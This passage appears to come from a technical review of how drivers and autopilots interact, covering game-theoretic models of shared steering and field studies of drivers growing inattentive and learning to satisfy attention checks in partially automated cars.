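Updating a belief only redistributes probability among the possibilities in the model. Suppose a driver strictly alternates between accepting and refusing lane changes. After 100 attempts, the autopilot considers α = 0.5 nearly two million times as likely as either 0.25 or 0.75. It is almost certain that α = 0.5, so it gives each response a 50% chance, although the driver's next response is perfectly predictable. Ascencio Trejo and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their own method, which can't identify behaviour outside its bank of policies.

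Nikolaidis and colleagues found a similar failure in a pilot study of 30 people, where they gave the table-carrying robot a memory of one step (k = 1). Sometimes the person and the robot switched to each other's modes at once. The person then went back to their original mode, which the robot had just used. The robot inferred that the person was adaptable and kept insisting, although the person was being stubborn. These oscillations occurred in 23% of the samples, and some participants were strongly dissatisfied. With a memory of three steps, the robot interpreted the behavior correctly.

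In the model, α is a trait of the person, but in later experiments by Nikolaidis and colleagues, some people's stubbornness came partly from their experience with the robot. A longer memory wouldn't have fixed this problem. When 43 people repeated the table task, only 13% of those who had held out the first time gave way the second time, even though their trust in the robot had risen. In another experiment, 58 people carried the table and then had to pass the robot in a hallway. Of those who had held out with the table, 79% held out again. Several explained that the robot had given in before, so they expected it to do so again. Nikolaidis and colleagues suggest that people become less adaptable as they come to see the robot as more adaptable, but they didn't test this.

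On the two-lane road, a driver who has learned that the autopilot gives up after two refusals can refuse twice on every trip. Each trip then earns 6 − 1.6 = 4.4, less than the 6 it would earn if the autopilot never tried. An autopilot that carried its belief over from trip to trip would soon settle on α = 0 and stop trying, which would restore the reward to 6. But it would never find out whether the driver would have accepted the fast lane from an autopilot that didn't give in.

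A planner could include this kind of learning by adding another variable to the state, such as how often the autopilot has recently given way. This works if the driver judges the autopilot by its past behaviour. But a driver who knows the autopilot's policy in advance, like the one in Dimitrakakis and colleagues' model, may respond to things the autopilot would do but has never done, which can't be found in a record of past trips.

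## Driver and autopilot sharing the steering torque

Engineers who design steering assistance avoid most of the planning difficulties described so far by narrowing the problem. The driver and the autopilot turn the same wheel at the same time, and each chooses only how much torque to apply. The engineers assume that the car's motion is linear, so doubling the torque doubles its effect, and that penalties are quadratic, so doubling an error quadruples the penalty. They also assume that the driver responds optimally. Each party's best policy is then to apply torque in proportion to the car's deviation from its path. A computer can find the right proportions by solving matrix equations, without searching over policies.

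### One lane error and two corrections

Suppose a car is 1 unit to the side of where it should be. The autopilot corrects the error by u and the driver by v, which leaves an error of 1 − u − v. Each tries to minimize the square of the remaining error plus the square of its own effort. The two no longer share one reward, because each one's objective leaves out the other's effort.

For a given v, the autopilot's cost is lowest at u = (1 − v)/2. Likewise, the driver's best reply to a given u is v = (1 − u)/2. If both choose at once, the Nash equilibrium is u = v = 1/3, the only point where both conditions hold. Each party's cost there is 1/9 + 1/9 = 2/9.

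If the autopilot commits first, the driver will correct half of whatever it leaves, so the autopilot's cost is (1 − u)²/4 + u², which is lowest at u = 1/5. The driver then does 2/5, and the autopilot's cost is 1/5. The autopilot lowers its cost by leaving more of the work to the driver, and the car ends up further from its path. A designer may well not want this result, but it comes from the autopilot's objective. An autopilot that commits first but also counts the driver's costs does more of the work than the driver.

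| Arrangement | Autopilot's correction | Driver's correction | Remaining error | Autopilot pays | Driver pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both choose at once | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| Autopilot commits, counting its own cost | 1/5 | 2/5 | 2/5 | 0.20 | 0.32 |
| Autopilot commits, counting both costs | 3/7 | 2/7 | 2/7 | 0.27 | 0.16 |
| Both minimise the total cost | 2/5 | 2/5 | 1/5 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

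The last row has the lowest total, but it needs the driver's cooperation. A driver minimising only their own cost would respond to a correction of 2/5 with 3/10.

### From one correction to a whole manoeuvre

A real car needs several numbers to describe its state, such as its distance from the path, its heading and the angle of the wheel. Write them as a list x. The linear model is

x_{k+1} = A x_k + B₁ u_k + B₂ v_k,

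where the matrix A describes how the car moves by itself, and B₁ and B₂ describe the effects of the two parties' steering. Each party i pays xᵀQ_i x at every step, a weighted sum of squares and products of the deviations, plus a multiple of its own squared effort.

As with a fixed driver, the calculation starts at the last step and works backwards. In the one-step example, if the error before the correction is x, each party's equilibrium cost is (2/9)x². When one more step remains, leaving an error of 1 adds 1 to each party's cost now and 2/9 later, or 11/9 in total. Each party then corrects 11/31 of the error, about 35.5%, and adding further steps hardly changes this figure. The cost is always a multiple of x² and the correction a multiple of x.

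With several state variables, the coefficient of x² becomes a matrix P_i for each party. These matrices are computed from Riccati equations, which are coupled because the autopilot's matrix at each step depends on the driver's and vice versa. For six state variables, each matrix has only 21 distinct entries, whereas planning over a grid with ten levels per variable would require a million states.

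The best policy for the autopilot to commit to is also easy to compute here, though the problem was NP-hard when the driver could switch the autopilot off once some limit was passed. In the linear model, a small change in one party's steering produces a small, proportional change in the other's.

### When the driver and the car swerve in opposite directions

*Game Theoretic Modelling of a Human Driver's Steering Interaction* (Na and Cole, 2015) applied this approach to collision avoidance. The car has active front steering, which adds its own angle to the driver's, so the driver and the system share the steering angle rather than the torque. The car is travelling at 20 metres per second when an obstacle appears ahead. The system starts a lane change to the left while the driver swerves right.

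Na and Cole compare four kinds of interaction. The one-step model can reproduce the main differences between them if the autopilot's target position for the car is +1, the driver's is −1, and the car starts at 0.

| Interaction | Autopilot steers | Driver steers | Car ends at | Autopilot pays | Driver pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each ignores the other | 1/2 | −1/2 | 0 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Each anticipates the other (Nash) | 1 | −1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
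| Driver commits first (Stackelberg) | 4/5 | −3/5 | 1/5 | 1.28 | 1.80 |
| Each counts both path errors (Pareto) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

In the full simulation with equal weights, Na and Cole likewise found that both parties steered harder in the Nash case than when they ignored each other, because each tried to cancel the other's steering. In the Pareto case, neither party steered. In their Stackelberg case, the driver is the leader, on the assumption that an experienced driver knows how the system will react. The leader again steers less, so the car passes closer to the automation's path.

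To find the leader's plan, Na and Cole substitute the follower's best reply into the leader's predictions of where the car will go. This leaves a least-squares problem, which is quick to solve. The driver then applies only the first steering angle in the plan and works out a new plan 0.01 seconds later. So the driver never has to carry out most of the plan, unlike the autopilot that had to skip the shortcut.

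With equal weights, three of the four interactions send the car down the middle of the road, towards the obstacle that the driver and the autopilot were both trying to avoid. This is hard to prevent with quadratic costs because they treat the midpoint between two paths as a compromise, when it can be worse for a swerving car than either path.

### Fitting the model to people

In *Theoretical and Experimental Investigation of Driver Noncooperative-Game Steering Control Behavior*, Na and Cole (2021) tested whether real drivers anticipate the automation. They measured how six people steered in a fixed-base simulator (one whose cabin doesn't move) when the automation intervened, then adjusted the weights in the Nash model to match each driver's steering-wheel angles. The fitted model followed the trend of the drivers' behaviour and did better than the classic model of driver steering.

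*Experimental Evaluation of a Game-Theoretic Human Driver Steering Control Model* (Na and Cole, 2022) reaches a more cautious conclusion. It also used six drivers in a simulator, and it compared the models' errors for each driver. The Nash model was significantly better than the conventional model for three drivers and statistically equivalent for the other three. This is modest support for the Nash model, especially from so few people.

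The models are hard to tell apart partly because a driver who ignores the automation can look like one who anticipates it. In the one-step example, when the autopilot corrects 1/3, a driver who anticipates it also corrects 1/3, and so does a driver who ignores it and cares half as much about the lane error. Only a change in the autopilot's behaviour separates them. If the autopilot drops to 1/5, the driver who anticipates it raises their correction to 2/5, while the driver who ignores it stays at 1/3.

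Guo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A game-theoretic driver steering model with individual risk perception field generation*, used a larger sample of thirty people in a driving simulator. They added an estimate of the risk each driver perceives, based on how severe crash injuries would be and how the danger fades with distance. The combined model had the lowest prediction errors of those compared and captured differences between individuals. Drivers seem to differ at least partly in where they see danger, which the weights of a plain steering game don't describe directly.

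A driver model that doesn't use game theory can also fit well. *Modeling and analysis of driver behavior under shared control* (2020) describes drivers by their vision, their muscles and the guiding forces they feel in the wheel. For 14 participants at 60 km/h, the simulated path differed from the measured one by 0.22 metres on average, and by 0.37 metres for the worst-fitting participant. A close match to a driver's path is therefore weak evidence that the driver is playing a Nash equilibrium.

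### Recovering a driver's costs

An autopilot that models steering as a game with the driver must infer the weights in the driver's cost function from the driver's behaviour. Kumar and Reddy (2026), in *Solution Sets for Inverse Infinite-Horizon Linear-Quadratic Descriptor Differential Games*, show that this behaviour does little to determine the weights. In their lane-keeping example, the driver and the automation both apply torque to the wheel. The driver's policy consists of two numbers, the torque per unit of lane error and the torque per unit of heading error. But the driver's cost function has eight unknown weights, so at least six of them remain free.

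Some of this freedom is harmless, because multiplying all the weights by the same positive number never changes behaviour, but the rest is not. Kumar and Reddy started from known costs, computed the resulting behaviour, and tried to recover the costs from it. Even when they ruled out weights on products of different deviations, they got the following for the driver.

| What the weight applies to | True weight | Recovered weight |
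|---|---|---|
| Lane error | 1.0 | 0.308 |
| Heading error | 0.5 | 0.801 |
| Steering angle | 0.1 | −0.991 |
| Driver's own torque | 2.0 | 0.967 |
| Automation's torque | 0.5 | 0.237 |

The recovered weights describe a driver who cares more about heading than lane position and prefers large steering angles. Together with the automation's recovered costs, they still reproduce the original behaviour exactly. But an engineer who used these weights to design a new autopilot could mispredict how the driver would respond to it.

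Without that restriction, the recovered costs allowed two equilibria, one matching the observed driving and one quite different. Kumar and Reddy also tried a method that assumes the steering angle responds to torque with a delay, although in their model it responds immediately. The costs recovered by this method allowed four equilibria, none of which matched the observed driving. These problems arose even though the data were noise-free and came from a simulated driver who was actually playing the game.

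### Adapting the autopilot's share

Recent work adjusts the balance between driver and autopilot while they drive. *An Adaptive Transition Framework for Game-Theoretic Based Takeover* (Shehmar, Taylor and Hashemi, 2025) studies how a car should hand control back to a driver. The framework multiplies the driver's full weight on tracking errors by α and the autopilot's by 1 − α, then raises α to 1 by the end of the handover. In the one-step example, with full weights of 1, the autopilot corrects (1 − α)/2 and the driver α/2, so the total stays at 1/2 as α rises.

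To estimate the full weights, Shehmar and colleagues asked ten licensed drivers aged 23 to 32 to follow a set path in a simulator, and recorded two runs from each. They fixed the weight on effort at 1, which sets the overall scale, and fitted the rest by regression. They then simulated a five-second handover at 120 km/h with an obstacle to avoid.

In a double lane change, sharing control equally during the handover reduced a combined measure of path error, instability and steering effort by 10.6% compared with an abrupt handover. An adaptive rule that gives the autopilot more weight when the car strays did best. The paper describes its improvement as a further reduction of 14.4%. In a single lane change modelled on one participant, the adaptive rule also roughly halved the range of the driver's steering inputs.

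These gains depend on simulated drivers whose concern for the path rises and falls with α, but a designer can change only the autopilot's weights, not a person's. If the autopilot's weight falls to 1/2 while the driver's stays at 1, the driver in the one-step example corrects 2/5, not the 1/4 the model predicts. The adaptive rule also keeps the driver's weight at or below half its full value until the handover ends, when the weight jumps to its full value. Shehmar and colleagues plan to test live shared control with people, which should show whether that jump matters.

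*Cyber Racing Coach* (2025) uses an assistance level, rather than a game-theoretic model, to set how strongly the system turns the wheel. At level 100, the car can complete a racetrack by itself as long as the driver barely disturbs the wheel. By the end of the programme, the driver does all the steering. This method doesn't require the driver's cost function, but it doesn't predict how the driver will react to the torque.

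The autopilot can also choose its policy without assuming that the driver has reached an equilibrium. The bank of human policies that Ascencio Trejo and colleagues use, described in the previous section, is easy to compute in the one-step example. A driver who ignores the autopilot corrects 1/2, and the autopilot's best reply is 1/4. A driver who expects that reply corrects 3/8. Repeating these steps brings the driver's correction closer to 1/3. If the autopilot considers these two drivers equally likely, it expects a correction of 7/16 and should correct 9/32 itself. It needs only the driver's average correction because, with quadratic costs, uncertainty about the driver adds the same amount to the cost of every choice.

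Their method also handles nonlinear motion, but the matrix equations then become differential equations that they can solve only approximately.

### Several equilibria or none

The coupled equations can have many solutions or none. Suppose the one-step example has no penalty on effort. If both parties want to remove the lane error, any pair of corrections that adds up to 1 is an equilibrium, and the equations don't determine which pair they choose. If one wants the car at +1 and the other at −1, there is no equilibrium, because each can always gain by steering harder. With a small effort weight r, an equilibrium exists, but the two steer by 1/r in opposite directions. A weight of 0.1, for example, gives corrections of 10 and −10, which cancel out.

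Positive effort weights prevent these failures, but not all failures. Kumar and Reddy's example has two equilibria even though both parties have positive weights on their own effort. Shehmar and colleagues' claim that shared steering is stable depends on the equilibrium being unique. If there are several, the driver and the autopilot could follow policies from different equilibria, and the resulting pair of policies might not be an equilibrium.

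### What the linear form leaves out

Shehmar and colleagues' linear model is a good approximation of a car only up to a sideways acceleration of about 4 m/s². Their model and Na and Cole's also assume constant speed, so neither the driver nor the autopilot can brake in either model, even though braking is often the best way to avoid a collision.

Driver overrides don't fit the quadratic costs. On the two-lane road, taking over reduced the reward by 2 however briefly the driver intervened, whereas in a steering game a small enough torque adds almost nothing to the cost. If the system switches itself off when the driver pulls hard on the wheel, the relation between torque and motion is also no longer linear.

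This model can represent some mistaken beliefs. A driver who thinks the car turns more sharply than it does has the wrong matrices for the car's dynamics, but their best reply to a linear autopilot is still linear. Na and Cole rule out even this mistake by assuming the driver knows the car's dynamics fully, which they consider reasonable for experts and perhaps for ordinary drivers with a lot of training in that car. A driver who overestimates the chance of a crash in the fast lane is harder to represent, because a crash is a sudden event rather than a deviation that grows smoothly.

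Choosing a lane poses the same problem as choosing which way to swerve. Na and Cole give the driver and the autopilot their target paths in advance, so the steering game does not model how either one chooses its path.

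## How real drivers change when they use driving automation

Studies of people using partial automation provide a rough check on these models. A partially automated car steers and controls its own speed, but the driver has to keep watching the road and be ready to take over. In the longest studies, researchers lent people a car for four to eight weeks and used cameras inside it to record how their behaviour changed. Many drivers became less attentive while the automation was on, and some learned how little they had to do to pass its attention checks.

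The studies recorded where drivers looked, whether they held the wheel, what else they were doing and how often the car warned them. None of them measured a driver's policy as the models define it, which would require estimating the probability of an override in every situation. A driver looking at a phone is presumably less likely to override in time, but the studies don't show how much less likely.

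### Learning to satisfy an attention check

Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2024), in *Finding windows of opportunity*, followed 14 people who had never used partial automation. Each drove a 2020 Tesla Model 3 for a month, and together they covered 12,161 miles with Autopilot on. The researchers were from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US non-profit, and the AgeLab at MIT.

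Autopilot measured attention by the turning force on the steering wheel. If the sensor registered too little force, the central screen showed a grey icon, a message and a flashing blue light. If the driver did not respond, the icon turned red and the car beeped within about 15 seconds. If the driver still did not respond, the car slowed down and locked the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip. The driver could stop the sequence earlier by nudging the wheel, turning a dial on it or pressing a stalk. These alerts are part of the autopilot's policy, and the volunteers could learn them from experience.

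| Week | Alerts that stopped at the grey icon, per 1,000 miles | Alerts that escalated, per 1,000 miles | Lockouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 262 | 4.2 | 9 |
| 2 | 284 | 2.5 | 4 |
| 3 | 328 | 2.1 | 2 |
| 4 | 331 | 1.5 | 1 |

Drivers triggered the mild alert more often as the weeks went on, but they let it escalate less often. Some early alerts came from people still learning to use the system. In the first week, drivers already had a hand on the wheel at the start of 80% of alerts, so they were probably holding it too lightly for the sensor. By the fourth week this had fallen to 43%, and most alerts started when the driver wasn't holding the wheel.

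Around the mild alerts, the share of time drivers had no hands on the wheel rose by 33 percentage points between the first week and the fourth. Drivers still took about 2.8 seconds to put a hand back on the wheel, but they let go about a second sooner once the alert had stopped. The share of time they spent looking away from both the road and the screen rose by 9 percentage points, as did the share they spent on activities unrelated to driving.

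Growing inattention alone would probably have increased escalations, because the first alert is silent and easy to miss. Learning what the icon meant could explain why escalations fell, but not why drivers let go of the wheel sooner afterwards. The most likely explanation is that they were responding to the check itself. In IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024), the institute's president, David Harkey, similarly says that people who learn that paying attention means nudging the wheel will do that.

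Mueller and colleagues analysed behaviour only from ten seconds before each alert sequence to ten seconds after it. Drivers' behaviour triggers the alerts, so their hands may have been on the wheel more often during the rest of the trip. The video also didn't show where drivers were looking during about a third of the mild alerts, for instance at night or when they wore sunglasses.

### Growing inattention

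In *Rinse and repeat* (2024), Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues studied 29 people who each had a Volvo S90 for four weeks. The data cover about 8,620 miles of highway driving, most of it without Pilot Assist, Volvo's partial automation. The researchers measured how often drivers did things that need both eyes and hands, such as using a phone, eating or grooming. Because of two software updates during the project, three groups of drivers each used a different version.

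| Group | Distracted with Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 | Weeks 3–4 | Distracted without automation, weeks 1–2 | Weeks 3–4 | Hours with Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 and 3–4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (before both updates) | 5.7% | 18.8% | 12.1% | 16.8% | 1.6 and 1.0 |
| B (between the updates) | 7.4% | 24.7% | 12.8% | 9.6% | 2.4 and 0.6 |
| C (after both updates) | 31.8% | 33.7% | 15.2% | 18.7% | 18.0 and 7.9 |

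Groups A and B began cautiously and were less distracted with the automation on than off. In the second half of the month, they were more distracted with it on. The evidence for this reversal is weak, because group B used Pilot Assist for only about 36 minutes in the last two weeks. Its 24.7% distraction rate therefore amounts to about nine minutes across ten people, and one driver eating a long meal could account for much of that. The increase in the odds of distraction was statistically significant for group B but not for group A.

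IIHS's earlier report *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* found that drivers were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement after a month with Pilot Assist. That result isn't independent support, because it came from an earlier analysis of group A.

Drivers in Group C were distracted about a third of the time from the start. Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues suggest in the journal version, *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers* (2025), that these drivers may have become distracted sooner partly because they drove more on highways. If they did adapt, they may have done so within days, which a two-week average can't show.

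Some of the change over time may have nothing to do with automation. In *Driver behavior while using Level 2 vehicle automation*, Cooper, Crabtree and colleagues (2023) had 30 drivers new to partial automation commute on highways around Salt Lake City for six to eight weeks, each in one of five models equipped with it. On one random day each week, the participants had to drive without automation. The researchers coded 297 hours of video.

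Secondary tasks became more common over the weeks. Texting was rare in the first week and much more frequent afterwards, perhaps because people got used to the car or the cameras. But secondary tasks were no more common overall with automation on than on the days without it. They were more common only in comparison with the stretches where drivers chose to drive manually. Drivers were more likely to choose manual control in heavy traffic or bad weather, when they may also have been less willing to text. Reagan and colleagues' comparison with manual driving could have the same bias.

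Like the Tesla drivers, Cooper and colleagues' participants triggered more system warnings as the weeks passed. The analysis fitted a straight-line trend, so it can't show whether the increase had levelled off by the end of the study.

Other changes happen within a single trip. *Visual attention and steering wheel control* (Morando, Gershon and colleagues, 2021) studied 16 Tesla owners on free-flowing highways. Glances down and towards the central screen increased by more than 18% immediately after drivers switched Autopilot on, and hands-free driving increased by 32%. A driver who changes in this way on every trip can still be a fixed driver, as long as the state records whether Autopilot is on.

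*A model for naturalistic glance behavior around Tesla Autopilot disengagements* describes a statistical model that reproduces where drivers look around the time they switch Autopilot off. The model is based on data from 290 non-emergency disengagements. Such a model could be used to simulate a driver whose behavior stays fixed, but it would need more data to represent how that behavior changes over several weeks.

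Whether drivers seem to change also depends on what is measured. *Driver Adaptation to Partially Automated Driving in Urban Environments* (2026) reports on 22 people who made five drives with automation, the last of which ended in a system failure. The share of time they spent looking away from the road stayed near 20% throughout. Individual glances away tended to get longer over the first four drives, then became shorter on the fifth, even before the failure. Measuring only the share of time can therefore miss a change that matters for safety, because a hazard is more likely to appear unseen during a longer glance.

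### How fast drivers change

These results allow a rough estimate of ρ, the driver's policy change per trip. A rise of 33 percentage points in driving with no hands counts as a policy change of 0.66, because the share of time with a hand on the wheel falls by the same amount. Spread over the three weeks between the first and fourth weeks, that is 0.22 per week. Mueller and colleagues' data cover 1,233 trips, about 22 per person per week, so the change per trip is about 0.01. The Volvo figures come from the same calculation, with two weeks between the midpoints of the two periods and four to eight highway trips per person per week.

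| Drivers | Behaviour | Rise in its share of time | Change per week | Change per trip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla | no hands on the wheel, around mild alerts | 33 points | 0.22 | 0.01 |
| Volvo, group A | distraction with Pilot Assist | 13.1 points | 0.13 | 0.025 |
| Volvo, group B | distraction with Pilot Assist | 17.3 points | 0.17 | 0.04 |
| Volvo, group C | distraction with Pilot Assist | 1.9 points | 0.02 | 0.003 |

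Hand position and distraction stand in here for the driver's actions in the model. These numbers are averages over people and situations, while ρ is the largest change in any state between two consecutive trips. If the mix of situations stayed the same, at least one driver must have changed at least as fast as the average in some situation, and some drivers probably changed much faster.

Without its constants, the earlier bound of ρ^(3/7) gives losses of 0.08 to 0.25 per trip for the changes in the table, so the drivers change slowly enough for the bound to look useful. But with its constants, the bound is uninformative for at least 77 million trips, or about 67,000 years at 22 trips a week.

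The theory also requires that the changes eventually die down. Some of the Tesla drivers' behaviour seemed to settle. The mild alerts became about half a second shorter after the first week and then stayed at roughly that length, and their rate hardly changed between the third and fourth weeks. Mueller and colleagues say they can't tell whether the drivers had reached a stable pattern by the end of the month.

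A driver's behavior can't drift in one direction forever, since a driver who never holds the wheel can't hold it any less. A limit on total change fits drivers who drift this way better than a limit on change per trip.

The measurements closest to overriding changed much less than attention did. Cooper and colleagues' participants used automation more than 70% of the time on highways, and neither how much they used it nor how soon they switched it back on showed a significant trend over the weeks. In the Volvo study, the odds of using either Pilot Assist or cruise control alone were 10% lower in the second half of the month. An autopilot that recorded only when people switched it on and off could easily classify them as drivers who don't adapt and fail to detect the decline in their attention.

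Drivers also differed widely. The Tesla drivers triggered an average of 276 alerts each, with a standard deviation of 381, and one person accounted for 12 of the 16 lockouts. Among Cooper and colleagues' participants who received warnings, the rate ranged from 0.03 to 1.93 warnings per minute. An autopilot tuned to the average driver could therefore fit many individuals badly.

### Best responses and memory

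For a driver who wants their hands free, doesn't mind the grey icon and hates losing Autopilot, the best response to the Tesla alerts is to wait for the icon, nudge the wheel and let go again. Mueller and colleagues cite survey evidence that regular users find the reminders only mildly annoying and lockouts far more unpleasant. The volunteers moved towards this response over several weeks, which fits the view of Dimitrakakis and colleagues that a best response is the point a driver reaches after adapting. It doesn't fit a driver who knows the autopilot's policy from the first trip.

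The evidence doesn't show that drivers best-respond, because nobody measured what they wanted or believed. Some of their behaviour also looks like misunderstanding. Three of the four drivers locked out of Autopilot tried to switch it back on during the same trip, in two cases after only two seconds.

The assumption that the driver and the autopilot share a reward looks weaker, because a driver who answers a text message gains something that a reward for fast and safe travel leaves out. Mistaken beliefs may also contribute to this behaviour, since drivers tend to think that such activities are safer with the automation on. The driver in the highway simulation of Dimitrakakis and colleagues overestimates the danger, whereas the people in these studies seem more likely to underestimate it, but the same model can represent either mistake. The studies give little support to the two-lane road example's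 rule that more exposure makes the driver warier, although none of them measured wariness about particular manoeuvres.

Alerts had only a small, brief direct effect on whether drivers held the wheel. Drivers had no hands on the wheel for 48% of the time before a mild alert and 35% of the time just after it. But they remembered how the alerts worked from one week to the next, so a model in which the driver remembers only the last three steps would miss most of what they learned. The data can't show how many trips back drivers remember. To find out, researchers would have to change the alerts and see how long the old habits lasted.

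The lockout also gives drivers a reason to plan ahead. A driver who nudges the wheel now to keep Autopilot for the rest of the trip is reacting to what the car would do later, which violates Nguyen-Tang and Arora's consistency condition.

Mueller and colleagues suggest that cars could start alerts earlier, or escalate them faster, for drivers who keep triggering them, but they say the idea needs testing. An autopilot would need a memory of past alerts, and drivers could presumably learn the new rule too.

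### When an update changes the autopilot

When a software update changes the autopilot, the driver has to adapt again. After Volvo's June 2017 update, a researcher on a test drive found that the steering stayed on in places where it used to drop out, such as curves and exits without lane markings. The July 2018 update made the hands-on-wheel warning more noticeable, with a picture of two hands, a change from amber to red and increasingly urgent tones. According to Volvo, the updates also let drivers steer more themselves before the lane centring became inactive. In the models, this corresponds to a lower penalty for a small override.

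Group C, which had the new warnings, took both hands off the wheel for an average of about 4 seconds at a time, compared with 11 seconds in group A's last two weeks. Volvo's representatives considered the shorter periods consistent with the new design. But group C was the most distracted, so a stronger reminder to hold the wheel didn't necessarily make people watch the road.

The groups differed in more than the updates. The researchers recruited group C by highway mileage, and its training emphasised the benefits of the automation, whereas the earlier training had emphasised its limits. No one in the study drove both before and after an update, so the results can't show how a driver with established habits adapts to a new version. The Tesla study doesn't show this either, because although its cars ran twelve software versions, Mueller and colleagues did not examine their effects.

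IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* describes a survey of 1,260 people who regularly use partial automation. Ford's and Nissan's systems stay on when the driver adjusts the steering within the lane, while General Motors' and Tesla's stop centring the car. IIHS suggests that letting drivers steer without losing the assistance may help keep them engaged, but the survey data on their behaviour are self-reported.

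*(Mis-)use of standard Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (FSD) Beta* (2023) reports interviews with 103 drivers who had both Tesla systems. They described less workload and stress with Autopilot, but more with FSD Beta. Some also described relying too much on Autopilot, but felt better able to take over with FSD Beta. If these accounts are accurate, the same person can become less watchful with one autopilot and more watchful with another, so a model of a driver's habits may not carry over to the next version of the software.

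Mueller and colleagues' cars ran software from 2021 and 2022, and IIHS (2024) notes that its ratings of two Tesla systems also used software from before Tesla's December 2023 recall. Neither source therefore allows a comparison of before and after the recall.
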